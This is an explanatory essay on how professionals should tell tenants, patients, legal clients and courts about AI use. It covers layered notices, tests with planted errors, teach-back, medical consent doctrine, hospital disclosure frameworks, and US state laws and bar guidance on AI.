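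Kirkby, Calvert and colleagues (2013), in *Informing Potential Participants about Research*, gave 44 people a three-layer information sheet for a study of blood pressure monitoring. Eighteen opened nothing and 18 stopped at the first layer. Four stopped at the second, which matched the sheet an ethics committee had approved, and four went on to the third.

Some people have trouble finding the second layer. In an early usability test in *Testing and Practical Implementation*, six of ten participants couldn't quickly find the extra information in an electronic consent form, and adding clearer buttons and icons didn't help in the next round.

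If the solicitor put the instruction about clause 14 of the lease behind a link that 4% of tenants opened, the instruction would help tenants catch 2.4% of errors instead of 60%, and the average loss prevented would fall from £600 to £24.

A notice that few people open hasn't always failed. Kirkby and colleagues' participants scored about 11 out of 15 on a test of understanding however much they had read, even if they had read nothing. This is probably because they already assumed, correctly, that the study would keep their data confidential. Kirkby and colleagues suggest that a standard information sheet might only need to mention what people wouldn't normally expect.

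The first layer of a notice should contain anything that would surprise the reader and anything the reader has to do. The model's version, the audit figures and the review procedure can go in the second layer, for the few who want them and for anyone who later investigates a mistake. The firm should count clicks to find out whether people open the second layer, because Kirkby and colleagues' participants did not accurately remember what they had opened.

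### Testing with planted errors

To test whether a notice leads to appropriate reliance, a firm can take ten old summaries that two solicitors have checked against the leases and delete a condition from five of them. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, so a missing break clause is better than a misspelt street name. Volunteers who resemble the firm's tenants then read the summaries with access to the leases, and the firm shows the notice to a randomly chosen group of them.

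For each summary, the volunteers say whether they would rely on it and, if not, what is wrong with it. A volunteer who rejects a faulty summary because the rent looks high hasn't caught the planted error. The firm should explain the errors to the volunteers afterwards and keep the altered summaries away from real clients.

Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that studies often treat as one: whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether the check changes what they do. The firm can record all three. If volunteers doubted the answer but never opened the lease, the firm needs to rewrite the instruction. If they read clause 14 and still missed the problem, they need help with the clause.

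Suppose the results look like this.

| Illustrative result | No notice | With the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty summaries caught | 20% | 35% |
| Sound summaries rejected | 5% | 20% |
| *d′* | 0.80 | 0.46 |

The last row, which measures how well people tell sound work from faulty work, comes out the same whether the firm counts the summaries that people accept or those they reject:

no notice: *z*(0.20) − *z*(0.05) = −0.842 + 1.645 = 0.80

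with the notice: *z*(0.35) − *z*(0.20) = −0.385 + 0.842 = 0.46

Readers who saw this notice caught 35% of the errors, which would please a firm that counted nothing else, but they also rejected 20% of the sound summaries. If the notice had made them more cautious without changing how well they told sound summaries from faulty ones, they would have rejected only about 12%. The notice therefore made them more suspicious and worse at telling the two apart.

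Faulty summaries are also much rarer in practice than in the test. Among 1,000 real tenants, 20 would have a faulty summary and 980 a sound one. With the notice, tenants would catch three more of the faulty summaries and reject 147 more of the sound ones. At the costs in the first lease example, the notice would prevent an average loss of £150 per tenant but cost £324.

Small tests can detect only large effects. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in *d′* from 0.80 to 0.46, the firm would need about 130 readers for each version, with each reader judging all ten summaries. In practice it would need more, because one person's ten judgements tend to be alike. About 22 readers for each version would be enough to detect an instruction that raised *d′* to 1.73, as the one about clause 14 did in an earlier illustration. So a small firm can find out whether a notice works very well, but it would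 probably miss one that does moderate harm.

In a small test, one group may accept every sound summary, and *z* of 100% is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does. Twenty out of 20 then becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports a test of this kind with 400 people. They answered questions from an American law school entrance exam, saw an AI model's advice, and could then change their answers. The advice was wrong about half the time. The table shows how often people followed advice that differed from their own answer, with the results converted to *d′*.

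| What came with the advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| A line telling people to verify it | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Highlighting on uncertain words | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| An answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Only the one-line reminder significantly improved appropriate reliance. Highlighting made people follow less of both kinds of advice. When the same people estimated the number of objects in a picture, none of the three additions significantly improved appropriate reliance.

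The general reminder's success is surprising because general warnings have a weak record. People saw it only a few times, after committing to an answer, so they had no chance to get used to it. The experiment also made many comparisons, so one significant improvement could be luck. A law firm would be unwise to copy the sentence into its summaries without testing it there.

Notices for experts need testing too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 doctors completed 20 hours of training in AI and then worked through six invented cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Doctors who received suggestions with planted errors had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores than those who received error-free suggestions.

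### Asking the tenant to explain it back

Planted errors show whether a notice works for tenants in general. To find out whether this tenant has understood it, the solicitor can use teach-back, a method from medicine in which patients explain in their own words what they have been told and the doctor corrects any misunderstanding.

*Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a meta-analysis of ways to improve patients' understanding before surgery. Interactive methods appeared to work better than others, particularly those with feedback or teach-back. Few doctors seem to use teach-back regularly. In a 2021 survey of trainee hospital doctors, 17% said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans.

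Asking people "Do you understand?" or "Was this helpful?" is a poor substitute for testing their understanding. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a study in Romania, found that how well patients thought they understood a consent form differed from how well they actually understood it. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, people rated test results about equally useful in percentages and in natural frequencies, but almost 30% interpreted the frequencies correctly and almost nobody did so with the percentages.

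The solicitor could ask the tenant, "If you got a job in another city next spring, how would you leave the flat?" A tenant who has read only the faulty summary will not mention the break clause, and the solicitor can then open the lease at clause 14 and ask again. Radin and colleagues similarly suggest that people who get a question wrong in their quiz should learn why instead of having to start again.

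A phone call like this takes a few minutes, which is justified for a £50,000 lease but not for a £500 one. On a website, a single question under the summary can partly replace the call. The answers also help the firm, because if several tenants in a row can't explain how to leave early, the notice is probably at fault.

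## Telling patients

The solicitor's use of teach-back comes from medicine, which also has well-developed law on what a professional must tell people before they decide. Under the doctrine of informed consent, a patient's agreement to treatment is valid only if the doctor has explained its benefits, its material risks and the reasonable alternatives. Courts have used three standards to decide what that explanation must include, and these have different implications for disclosing AI use.

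### Three standards for what a doctor must say

Under the professional standard, a doctor must mention what a reasonable doctor in the same position would mention. Doctors don't usually discuss the software that reads an electrocardiogram, so by this standard most could leave AI out as well. The reasoning is circular, since nobody has to mention AI until enough others do. The result could also reverse quickly, because once most hospitals in an area give notices, a doctor who doesn't give one departs from custom.

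The best-known American alternative comes from *Canterbury v. Spence*, which a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 1972. Jerry Canterbury, who was 19, fell from his hospital bed the day after back surgery and soon became paralysed from the waist down. His surgeon, William Spence, had not mentioned a risk of paralysis that he put at about 1%. The court held that a doctor's duty to disclose depends on what the patient needs to know, regardless of what other doctors usually say. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant when deciding. American states still disagree about which standard to use, according to *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*.

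Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, cite surveys suggesting that AI could meet this test. In one, 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI. They also cite the 63% who strongly want notification. Neither figure is conclusive, because people can want to know something that wouldn't change their decision. The experiment in which people became less willing to book an appointment with a doctor who used AI comes closer to the legal test. Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) quotes the law professor Sara Gerke, who thinks current consent doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases, though there are exceptions.

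The UK Supreme Court added a third standard in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention it, partly because she thought that women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The first limb of the court's test resembles the one in *Canterbury*. Under the second, a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would attach significance to it.

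Under the second limb, a patient who has told her doctor that she distrusts AI, or that an earlier tool got her diagnosis wrong, should hear about the AI even if most patients wouldn't care. Because the limbs are alternatives, tailoring disclosure to the patient can only add to the minimum that the first limb sets. A doctor can't use the second limb to withhold a material fact from a patient who seems unlikely to understand it, although patients may choose not to hear about risks.

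Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* cites the legal scholar Glenn Cohen's view that the duty to disclose is probably strongest when the doctor has no good reason to believe the AI's recommendation is correct. But telling the patient is a poor remedy then, because the doctor shouldn't be following the recommendation anyway.

### How much patients take in

All three standards concern what the doctor says, which patients may not understand or remember. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) describes consent forms from 15 academic medical centres with a median reading level of grade 13.9, roughly that of a second-year university student in the US. If a hospital adds a sentence about AI to such a form, many patients will not read that far.

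Discussion improves patients' understanding more than paper does. One systematic review covered by Koliou and colleagues found better comprehension with 11 of 13 interactive digital tools, and with all three kinds of conversation that used teach-back or a test with feedback. In a review limited to surgery, 21 of 30 studies found better comprehension soon afterwards. The effects on later recall were less consistent, so a patient who hears about an AI tool three months before an operation may have forgotten it by then.

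Rewriting those 15 forms with GPT-4 lowered their median reading level to grade 8.9, but in a Korean study of liver surgery, reviewers gave lower ratings to the descriptions of risk after an AI model had shortened the sentences. None of the document studies showed that patients understood more. There is even less direct evidence about AI notices. Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* points out that researchers have hardly measured whether patients understand AI disclosure forms or how often they opt out when they can.

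### Ask, tell or neither

Mello, Char and Xu offer hospitals a method for deciding which AI tools to tell patients about. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* sums up the choice as "Ask, tell, or neither?" and recommends that hospitals set a policy for each tool.

1. Estimate the risk of physical harm. This depends on how risky the tool is, how likely an error is to get past the staff, and how badly it could hurt the patient.
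2. Work out what the patient could do with the information. They might decline the tool, or they might protect themselves by acting differently, for example by questioning an odd sentence in an email.
3. Combine the answers. If the risk is high and the patient can act, ask for consent. If only one of these is true, tell the patient. If neither is true, do neither.
4. Write the explanation. It should cover the fact that the hospital uses the tool, what it does, roughly how it works and what the clinician does, why the hospital believes it improves care, how the hospital monitors it, and any choice the patient has.

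The first two steps use much the same factors as the calculation for the tenant's lease. Risk corresponds to *p* and *L*, and the patient's ability to act is close to *d*. The calculation multiplies these factors, so a warning that nobody can act on prevents no loss. Mello, Char and Xu, however, would tell patients about a high-risk tool even when the patients can do nothing about it.

Mello's hypothetical patient, Mr. Park, is one such case. His hospital uses a tool that scans 60 factors in his records every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse if it predicts a 25% or higher risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. His underlying conditions and recent surgery have made his vital signs unusual. The tool sends no alert, and he dies. Under the framework, the hospital should probably have told him about the tool because the risk was high, but he could hardly have noticed that an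 alert was missing. Telling him would have shown him respect without making him safer. Better monitoring of patients with unusual vital signs might have saved him.

*Consent All the Way Down* raises three objections to the framework. The first is about human review. Under the framework, a tool may not have to be disclosed because a clinician will catch its errors, yet Mello, Char and Xu accept that clinicians are busy and tend to defer to machines. There is some evidence for this worry in a 2023 study, summarized by a state legislator in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased model.

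The second objection is that the framework treats patients as too overloaded to hear about every tool, yet relies on a daughter to check an AI-written nursing note about her mother. These claims are compatible if notices are rare, and the tools are sorted to keep them rare. The daughter may still not know what a good nursing note contains, but she knows about her mother's fall, so she would need to hear something like "Check that the note mentions your mother's fall on Tuesday."

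The third objection seems the most serious. Hospitals have to estimate the risks themselves, and only 8% of health care organisations in a 2025 survey were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks. A hospital that doesn't know a tool's error rate can easily put the tool in the category that requires no work. One remedy is to require a notice until the hospital has measured the error rate.

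According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Mello, Char and Xu want hospitals to be open about their use of AI and to involve patients in governing it, even when they don't tell patients about a particular tool.

### Rose and Shapiro's three tiers

*An Ethically Supported Framework for Determining Patient Notification and Informed Consent Practices* (Rose and Shapiro, 2024) also sorts AI tools into those that need formal consent, those that need only notice and those that need neither, but it uses five criteria.

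| Question about the tool | Mello, Char and Xu | Rose and Shapiro |
|---|---|---|
| How much clinical risk does it add? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the patient do anything with the information? | Yes | Not a separate question |
| Does the patient deal with the AI directly? | Not a separate question | Yes |
| How independently does it act? | Covers only tools under human oversight | Yes |
| Does it depart from normal practice? | Not a separate question | Yes |
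| How much work would telling patients create? | Not a separate question | Yes |

According to *Artificial intelligence in trauma care*, Rose and Shapiro would ask patients for consent to autonomous or diagnostic systems that significantly change clinical practice, and notify them of supportive tools that a clinician oversees. Rose told the journalist Kusterbeck that patients may not need to know about a tool that doesn't change their care, but that she would want formal consent for one that significantly changed the treatment plan.

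Considering the work of obtaining consent is realistic, since it can delay treatment. But it also gives a hospital with a slower consent process a stronger excuse for skipping consent. Mello, Char and Xu ask what the patient can do with the information, and a patient's inability to act on it is a better reason for leaving a notice out.

Rose and Shapiro's question about autonomy is becoming more important. According to Stanford Health Policy's summary of their article, Mello, Char and Xu left out autonomous AI because it was rare in health care. Six months later, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, with doctors checking its work only at first. Patients request the renewals themselves, so asking for their consent would take little extra time.

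*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* adds a level called assent between simple notice and the full consent process. Assent might suit an AI scribe, software that listens to an appointment and drafts the notes. A doctor could say, "I'd like to use software that listens and writes my notes. Is that all right?" and switch it off if the patient objects.

### AI-drafted replies to patients' messages

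Patients now send their doctors many messages through online portals, and hospitals use AI to draft the replies. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) tested how patients react. They invited 2,511 members of a patient advisory panel at Duke University Health System in North Carolina, and 1,455 took part.

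The experiment had 18 versions, combining three topics, two authors and three disclosures. The messages were about a prescription refill, a side effect, or a scan that might show cancer. Either doctors or GPT-3.5 wrote the reply, and doctors checked the AI's replies for accuracy, changing little. Each reply was attributed to a person, attributed to AI, or given no attribution. The attribution was sometimes false, which let the researchers separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label. Over three weeks, each participant rated one version for each topic on five-point scales.

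| Comparison | Difference in satisfaction |
|---|---|
| AI wrote the reply, compared with a doctor | +0.30 |
| Label said AI, compared with no label | −0.09 |
| Label said a person, compared with AI | +0.13 |

Patients also felt more cared for by the AI's replies, by 0.43 points, perhaps largely because those replies tended to be longer and more detailed.

The label's effect did not depend significantly on who had written the reply, so the effects can be added. An AI-written reply with an honest label would score about 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 points above a doctor's reply with no label. By that measure, a clinic that uses AI and says so would still do better than one that doesn't use AI. *Consent All the Way Down* treats lower ratings after disclosure as a real loss to patients, but here the loss was small. With no label, 81% of responses expressed satisfaction, compared with 78% when the label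 said AI.

The label's negative effect was no larger when the message was about possible cancer than when it was about a refill, though the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. This fits earlier experiments in which higher stakes didn't make people more cautious about AI. The participants were volunteers reading about imaginary problems in late 2023, and about 80% of those who reported their education had degrees. None of the replies contained planted errors, so the study didn't test whether a label helps patients catch errors.

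Cavalier and colleagues also asked participants to rank five disclosures. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". That wording would be inaccurate for a reply that an AI model wrote and Dr. T. approved, because it describes Dr. T. as the writer and the AI as support.

### What the rules require

The California law *AB-3030 Health care services* (California Legislature, 2024) has applied since 1 January 2025 to clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or talk to patients about their health. It requires these messages to include a disclaimer and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning of a letter or email, stay on display throughout an online chat or video, and be spoken at the start and end of a phone call. The law doesn't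 cover messages about appointments and bills.

None of this applies if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The exemption fits the calculation because review lowers the chance of an error, and it gives clinics that want to avoid the disclaimer a reason to review their messages. But the law doesn't define a review. A doctor who approves forty drafts in ten minutes may have read them all without checking any against the patient's record.

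AB 3030 also does not cover AI that helps doctors make decisions. The Medical Board of California notes that the state's Medical Practice Act does not require doctors to tell patients that they use AI. AB 1979, a bill before the legislature in summer 2026, would require clinics to ensure that clinicians can still exercise independent judgement when they use AI, but the board's summary of the bill includes no duty to tell patients.

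Since September 2025, Texas Senate Bill 1188 has required doctors who use AI for diagnosis both to review the records it creates and to tell the patient, as Pierce explains in *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access*. The duty covers recommendations about treatment based on the patient's records. In California, by contrast, a doctor's review can replace a notice.

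A second Texas law, House Bill 149, took effect in January 2026. TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law* says that providers must tell patients about AI used in their treatment by the date of service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Lawyers disagree about the law's scope. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* says it could affect virtually any AI system used in care. Reed Smith calls the wording "clunky" and expects the authorities to require notice that patients are interacting with AI. A risk score that only the surgeon sees might need disclosure under the first reading but not the second.

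Other states are legislating quickly. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counted more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of the year, and 29 of them became law, across 20 states. According to Holland & Knight (2026), Congress had passed nothing significant by May.

Hospitals elsewhere can turn to *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, guidance from the Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits American hospitals. It recommends telling patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and getting consent "where and when relevant", but defines neither phrase. A hospital could use Mello, Char and Xu's questions to decide what the phrases mean. It should write down its answers, because otherwise each department will decide for itself what is appropriate.

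### Overload and sutures

Many clinicians dislike the idea of telling patients about every AI tool. In the Texas focus groups reported in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, doctors worried about overwhelming patients, and one provider expected to spend most of each appointment explaining AI. Experience with privacy notices suggests this worry is reasonable. *Consent All the Way Down* cites a 2008 estimate that the average American would need about 30 working days a year to read every privacy policy they encounter.

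This is a good argument against telling patients about everything, but it doesn't justify silence about a tool that changed a patient's treatment. In one study of 42 heart patients, some didn't mind not being told about AI in scheduling, but 28 said it was important to hear about every use.

The comparison with sutures is harder to answer, and doctors also consult colleagues and textbooks without telling patients. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* argues that AI tools are different because doctors often can't explain the output, the evidence of benefit is inconsistent, and the tools usually prompt an action instead of supplying information. Hospitals also tend to push these tools on doctors who didn't ask for them.

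Those differences apply to a sepsis alert, but much less to an AI search tool that a doctor chooses to open and that cites its sources. Using one is close to looking something up in a textbook. Whether the tool contains AI is a worse test than whether the doctor can check its output and would have reached the same decision without it. If both are true, the suture comparison holds.

*Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) rejects a general duty to disclose and warns that compulsory notices could help doctors and hospitals avoid responsibility when a tool harms someone. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* raises a similar concern, arguing that telling patients about a tool does not lower the standard of accuracy it has to meet. A notice that names the responsible doctor at least makes it harder to shift the blame.

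### Whether a patient can refuse

Patients who can make their own decisions may refuse a treatment for any reason, including that an AI model recommended it. Refusing the AI while accepting the treatment is more complicated. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a claim to be left alone from a claim on the hospital's resources. A patient has a strong claim to stop a clinic from sending her records to an outside AI company, but a much weaker claim to have the hospital keep a complete AI-free service running for her.

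Temsah and colleagues compare the AI to a trainee in the operating theatre. Patients have an interest in knowing who takes a meaningful part in their care, even though a trainee isn't a treatment they can accept or refuse. They also point out that refusing AI can be sensible, since nobody knows how well a model works for a patient if developers tested it on few people like her.

They suggest that the doctor first ask what the patient means by AI and what worries her, then say what the AI contributes and whether her data leaves the hospital. Next the doctor works out which uses can be avoided, explains the alternatives and their drawbacks, and records what they agreed. The doctor should follow the patient's wishes where that is safe and feasible, and should not punish her with worse care. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*,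 would also respect a refusal when there is a reasonable alternative. Their paper is partly about Italy, where doctors have a duty to tell patients about AI.

A patient can usually refuse a scribe, a chatbot or an upload to an outside company, but not software built into the hospital's systems. One doctor in the Texas focus groups couldn't think of a way to turn some models off, and wondered whether they could still treat a patient who objected. Some participants preferred to tell patients about the AI without offering an opt-out. That is honest as long as the notice doesn't imply a choice. "We use an AI tool to watch for sepsis, and we can't switch it off for individual patients" is better than asking for a signature that has no effect.

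A patient who might refuse an AI risk score needs to hear about the tool before anyone runs it, because the surgeon can't forget the score after seeing it.

### A reply about dizziness

Suppose a patient writes through the portal that she has felt dizzy since starting a new blood pressure tablet. An AI model drafts a reply from her message and the medicines in her record, and her doctor reads it, corrects the dose and sends it. California's AB 3030 requires no disclaimer, because the doctor has reviewed the reply. In Texas the doctor would probably have to mention the AI if it had recommended the change of dose. Mello, Char and Xu would have the doctor tell her about the AI in either state.

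The patient can't judge whether the dose is right, but she knows something that neither the doctor nor the AI does, which is what she actually takes. The notice should make use of that:

> An AI tool drafted this reply from your message and the medicines in your record. Dr Amin read it and corrected the dose. If you take anything that isn't in your record, including tablets you bought without a prescription, please tell us today.

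A retired pharmacist could use more detail, such as when the medication list was last updated and whether Dr Amin checked for drug interactions, but the basic notice would still be enough for her. A clinic that sends hundreds of replies a day should include the notice only in replies that give advice about symptoms or medicines, because patients will stop reading it if it also appears on every refill reply.

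### A score that favours waiting

Suppose a man has a hernia that hurts when he lifts things, and he could have surgery now or wait and see. An AI model estimates that he has a 12% chance of a serious complication within 30 days of surgery, and his hospital's policy is to suggest waiting when the estimate is above 10%.

The AI's part is material by almost any test, since without the score the surgeon might have recommended the operation. The risk is substantial and the patient can act on the information, so Mello, Char and Xu would want the surgeon to ask for his consent. Rose and Shapiro would too, because the score changes the treatment plan.

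Telling him that AI produced the score is the easy part. The 10% cut-off matters as much, because it contains a judgement about what he values. If *B* is how much better off the operation would leave him than waiting, and *K* is how bad a complication would be, he should have the operation when his risk is below

*B*/*K*

A cut-off of 10% therefore assumes that a complication is ten times as bad as the operation is good. A warehouse worker who can't do his job with a hernia might consider a complication only five times as bad. His cut-off would be 20%, so with a risk of 12% he should have the operation. An office worker might agree with the hospital and wait. A doctor in the Texas focus groups similarly said that a model only gives a likelihood, and people have to decide what to do at each threshold.

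The score also describes only one of the two options. As Koliou and colleagues point out, a prediction doesn't identify the best treatment. They recommend checking that the model suits the patient, stating risks as counts over a defined period, and using the same outcomes for each option. The surgeon might say:

> Before you came in, you agreed that we could use an AI model to estimate your risk. Out of 100 people like you who have this operation now, it estimates that about 12 will have a serious complication within 30 days. It can't estimate what will happen if you wait, so I'll go through that separately. We usually suggest waiting when the figure is above 10, but that is our rule of thumb, and how much the hernia affects your work matters too.

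The surgeon can then ask him to explain the choice back. If he says "the computer decided I should wait", the conversation isn't finished.

If the patient is an anaesthetist, the surgeon could also tell her how the model has performed locally. If 26 of 200 past patients with similar scores had a serious complication, the observed rate is 13%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 18%. That is consistent with the model's 12%, but the interval includes the hospital's cut-off, so the data don't establish that her risk is above it. She might reasonably give the rule less weight and ask how many of the 200 had her other conditions.

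If the man had refused the AI model at the start, the surgeon could have estimated his risk from experience and published averages. The surgeon should tell him if that estimate is likely to be less accurate, and still let him choose between the operation and waiting.

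## Telling legal clients and courts

In *Montgomery*, a patient's particular concerns could only add to what the doctor had to explain. American rules can require a lawyer to explain more to some clients, but they also let a lawyer explain less to a client who knows more.

Comment 6 to Rule 1.0 of the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct covers how much a lawyer must tell a client to get informed consent. States adopt the Model Rules with their own changes. Under the version in Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.0 Terminology*, the lawyer must make reasonable efforts to give the client enough information to decide, which ordinarily means the facts, the advantages and disadvantages of the plan, and the alternatives. How much is enough depends partly on whether the client has experience with legal matters in general and with this type of decision, and whether another lawyer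 is independently advising the client on the consent.

A property developer who signs fifty leases a year has plenty of legal experience but may never have had to decide whether to settle a lawsuit. Independent advice matters most, because under the comment a lawyer can generally assume that a client who had it gave informed consent. That assumption is safe only if the adviser knew what the client was agreeing to. A company's own lawyers who approved a firm's terms in January did not advise on an AI tool the firm began using in June.

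None of these factors covers AI knowledge, so the lawyer has to ask about that separately.

The comment also puts the risk of a wrong guess on the lawyer. A lawyer need not repeat what the client already knows, but if the client didn't know it, the consent may be invalid. The sophisticated user defence puts that risk on the user instead. The lawyers' rule suits AI better, because few people can be sure what a client knows about a tool that changed last month, and adding two sentences is much less trouble than dealing with an invalid consent. The lawyer also can't usually treat a client's silence as agreement.

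### When a lawyer has to raise the subject

Comment 6 governs how much a lawyer explains. The ABA ethics committee's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, covers when a lawyer has to mention AI at all. A lawyer can turn the opinion into five questions.

1. Has the client asked how the lawyer did the work, or does the engagement agreement or the client's own guidelines for outside lawyers require disclosure? If so, the lawyer must tell the client.
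2. Will information about the client's matter go into a self-learning tool, meaning one that uses what people enter to improve its later answers? If so, the lawyer must get informed consent first.
3. Does the AI affect how the lawyer calculates the fee, or whether the fee is reasonable? If so, the lawyer must discuss it with the client.
4. Will the AI's output influence a significant decision, for example because the lawyer is relying on it to predict the result of a trial or to choose jurors? If so, the lawyer must discuss that too.
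5. If none of these applies, is the AI still worth mentioning? The lawyer weighs how important the tool is to the task, how important the task is to the case, what the tool does with the client's information, and whether knowing about it would affect the client's confidence in the work.

A lawyer has to tell any client, from a first-time litigant to a bank, about an AI prediction that will influence whether they settle. The client's experience affects how much the lawyer has to explain.

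The committee set a high standard for consent to self-learning tools. The lawyer has to explain why the tool would help, what kinds of information it would receive, and how other people might use that information against the client. A general clause in the engagement letter authorising AI is not enough. The risk exists even if only the firm's own lawyers use the tool, because one client's facts could turn up in an answer to a lawyer working for someone else.

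Lawyers need to explain their fees because AI can change them a lot. If a lawyer charges $300 an hour and a memo takes two hours with AI instead of ten, the bill should be $600, not $3,000. Under the opinion, it may also be unreasonable for a lawyer to keep the same fixed fee when the tool does most of the work quickly.

Client confidence is hard to weigh in the fifth question. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell even when people learned that AI had only proofread the text, so almost any use could affect a client's confidence. If every such loss counted, lawyers would have to mention spelling correction. It works better to ask whether a sensible client would have a reason to lose confidence. For example, a client might have hired the lawyer for her own judgement and received an AI model's instead.

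The fifth question also leaves the decision to the person with a reason to keep quiet. Italy avoids that problem by requiring professionals to tell every client about the AI they use.

### AI as a temporary lawyer

The opinion refers back to the committee's 1988 advice that a firm must tell the client, and get consent, if a temporary lawyer will work on the case without close supervision. If one of the firm's own lawyers directly supervises the work, the firm ordinarily doesn't have to mention the temporary lawyer. By hiring the firm, the client has agreed to rely on its lawyers' judgement, and they still apply that judgement to work they supervise.

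On this analogy, an AI model that drafts a memo for a lawyer to check and correct is like a supervised temporary lawyer. A lawyer who passes on the model's prediction of a trial's outcome without assessing the case is not supervising the model, and the client should know that.

Comparing AI to a temporary lawyer is useful because it focuses on what the supervising lawyer did with the output instead of which software produced it. But unlike AI, a temporary lawyer has a licence to lose and a duty to keep secrets, and can later explain a doubtful paragraph. AI drafts are also harder to supervise, because they read smoothly even where something is missing. A lawyer who cites supervision as a reason not to tell the client about AI use should therefore be able to say how they supervised the work.

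### What the states have added

The ABA's opinion interprets model rules, and the states have since written their own advice. In May 2026, the State Bar of California replaced its 2023 guidance with *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the new guidance, a lawyer has to decide what to tell a client based on the technology, its risks, the scope of the work and the client's sophistication, and has to keep reassessing that decision throughout the case. No official body has come much closer to explicitly recommending calibrated disclosure.

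California's duty is looser than the ABA's. A California lawyer "must consider" telling the client about planned AI use, and disclosure "may be appropriate" where AI materially affects how decisions are made. A lawyer who considers disclosure and decides against it has arguably complied. The ABA committee requires a discussion with the client whenever AI output influences a significant decision.

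The California guidance covers a wider range of tools. It requires a lawyer to get informed consent before entering confidential information into any generative AI tool that may pose material risks to confidentiality or security. That would include a tool that doesn't learn from the documents but stores them insecurely.

The guidance also covers agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks without a person prompting each step. The question about entering information into a tool assumes that a lawyer decides to enter it, but an agent with access to a firm's email and document folders may open a client's file without anyone making that decision. The guidance requires lawyers to limit such access and to keep agents from sending client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. A client deciding whether to consent would need to know what the agent can open more than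 the name of the product.

California may go further. Its bar has proposed a comment to Rule 1.4, the rule on communicating with clients. The proposal was still under consideration in June, according to Dent (2026), *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice*. Lawyers would have to give clients enough information whenever AI poses a significant risk or materially affects the scope, cost or manner of the work, or how the lawyer and client make decisions. "Manner" could cover nearly any case in which AI writes the first drafts. If disciplinary authorities read it that way, California would come close to requiring disclosure whenever lawyers use AI, and a client's sophistication would affect only what counts as enough information.

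The New York State Bar Association's governing body approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 31 October. Guideline 4A covers communication, disclosure and consent together, and the glossary has separate entries for "material use" and "consequential use", a useful distinction for a lawyer deciding what to mention. The guidelines are advice and do not amend the state's rules of conduct (Captain Compliance, *New York Bar Tells Lawyers*, 2026).

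Even clients with no interest in AI might want to know how it affects their bills. According to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*, lawyers should not charge for hours AI saved or for time spent learning to use a new tool. Under California's guidance, fee agreements should explain how AI affects the lawyer's rates. Lawyers there can pass on the cost of a specialised tool used for one client's case, but can't add a markup without the client's informed written consent.

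Law firms may find it harder to offer clients a choice about AI as it becomes part of ordinary office software. The Illinois ARDC, the agency that disciplines the state's lawyers, expects that firms may be unable to switch some features off, and encourages them to use secure business versions where they can't give clients an opt-out. Like the hospital with its sepsis tool, a firm that can't offer an opt-out should tell clients that.

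### What courts ask for

A judge is an unusually expert recipient who can look up every case in a brief, and opposing lawyers have every reason to do the same. In January 2026 a New York appeals court sanctioned a lawyer $7,500 for a brief with six fictitious cases, according to the newsletter Bad Faith's *What New York actually decided about AI in legal practice* (2026).

American courts rarely ban AI in court papers outright, according to the Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), written for New York's courts. Some courts require lawyers to disclose AI use, and others also require them to certify that they have checked the output. Still others only warn lawyers about the risks and remind them to verify their work.

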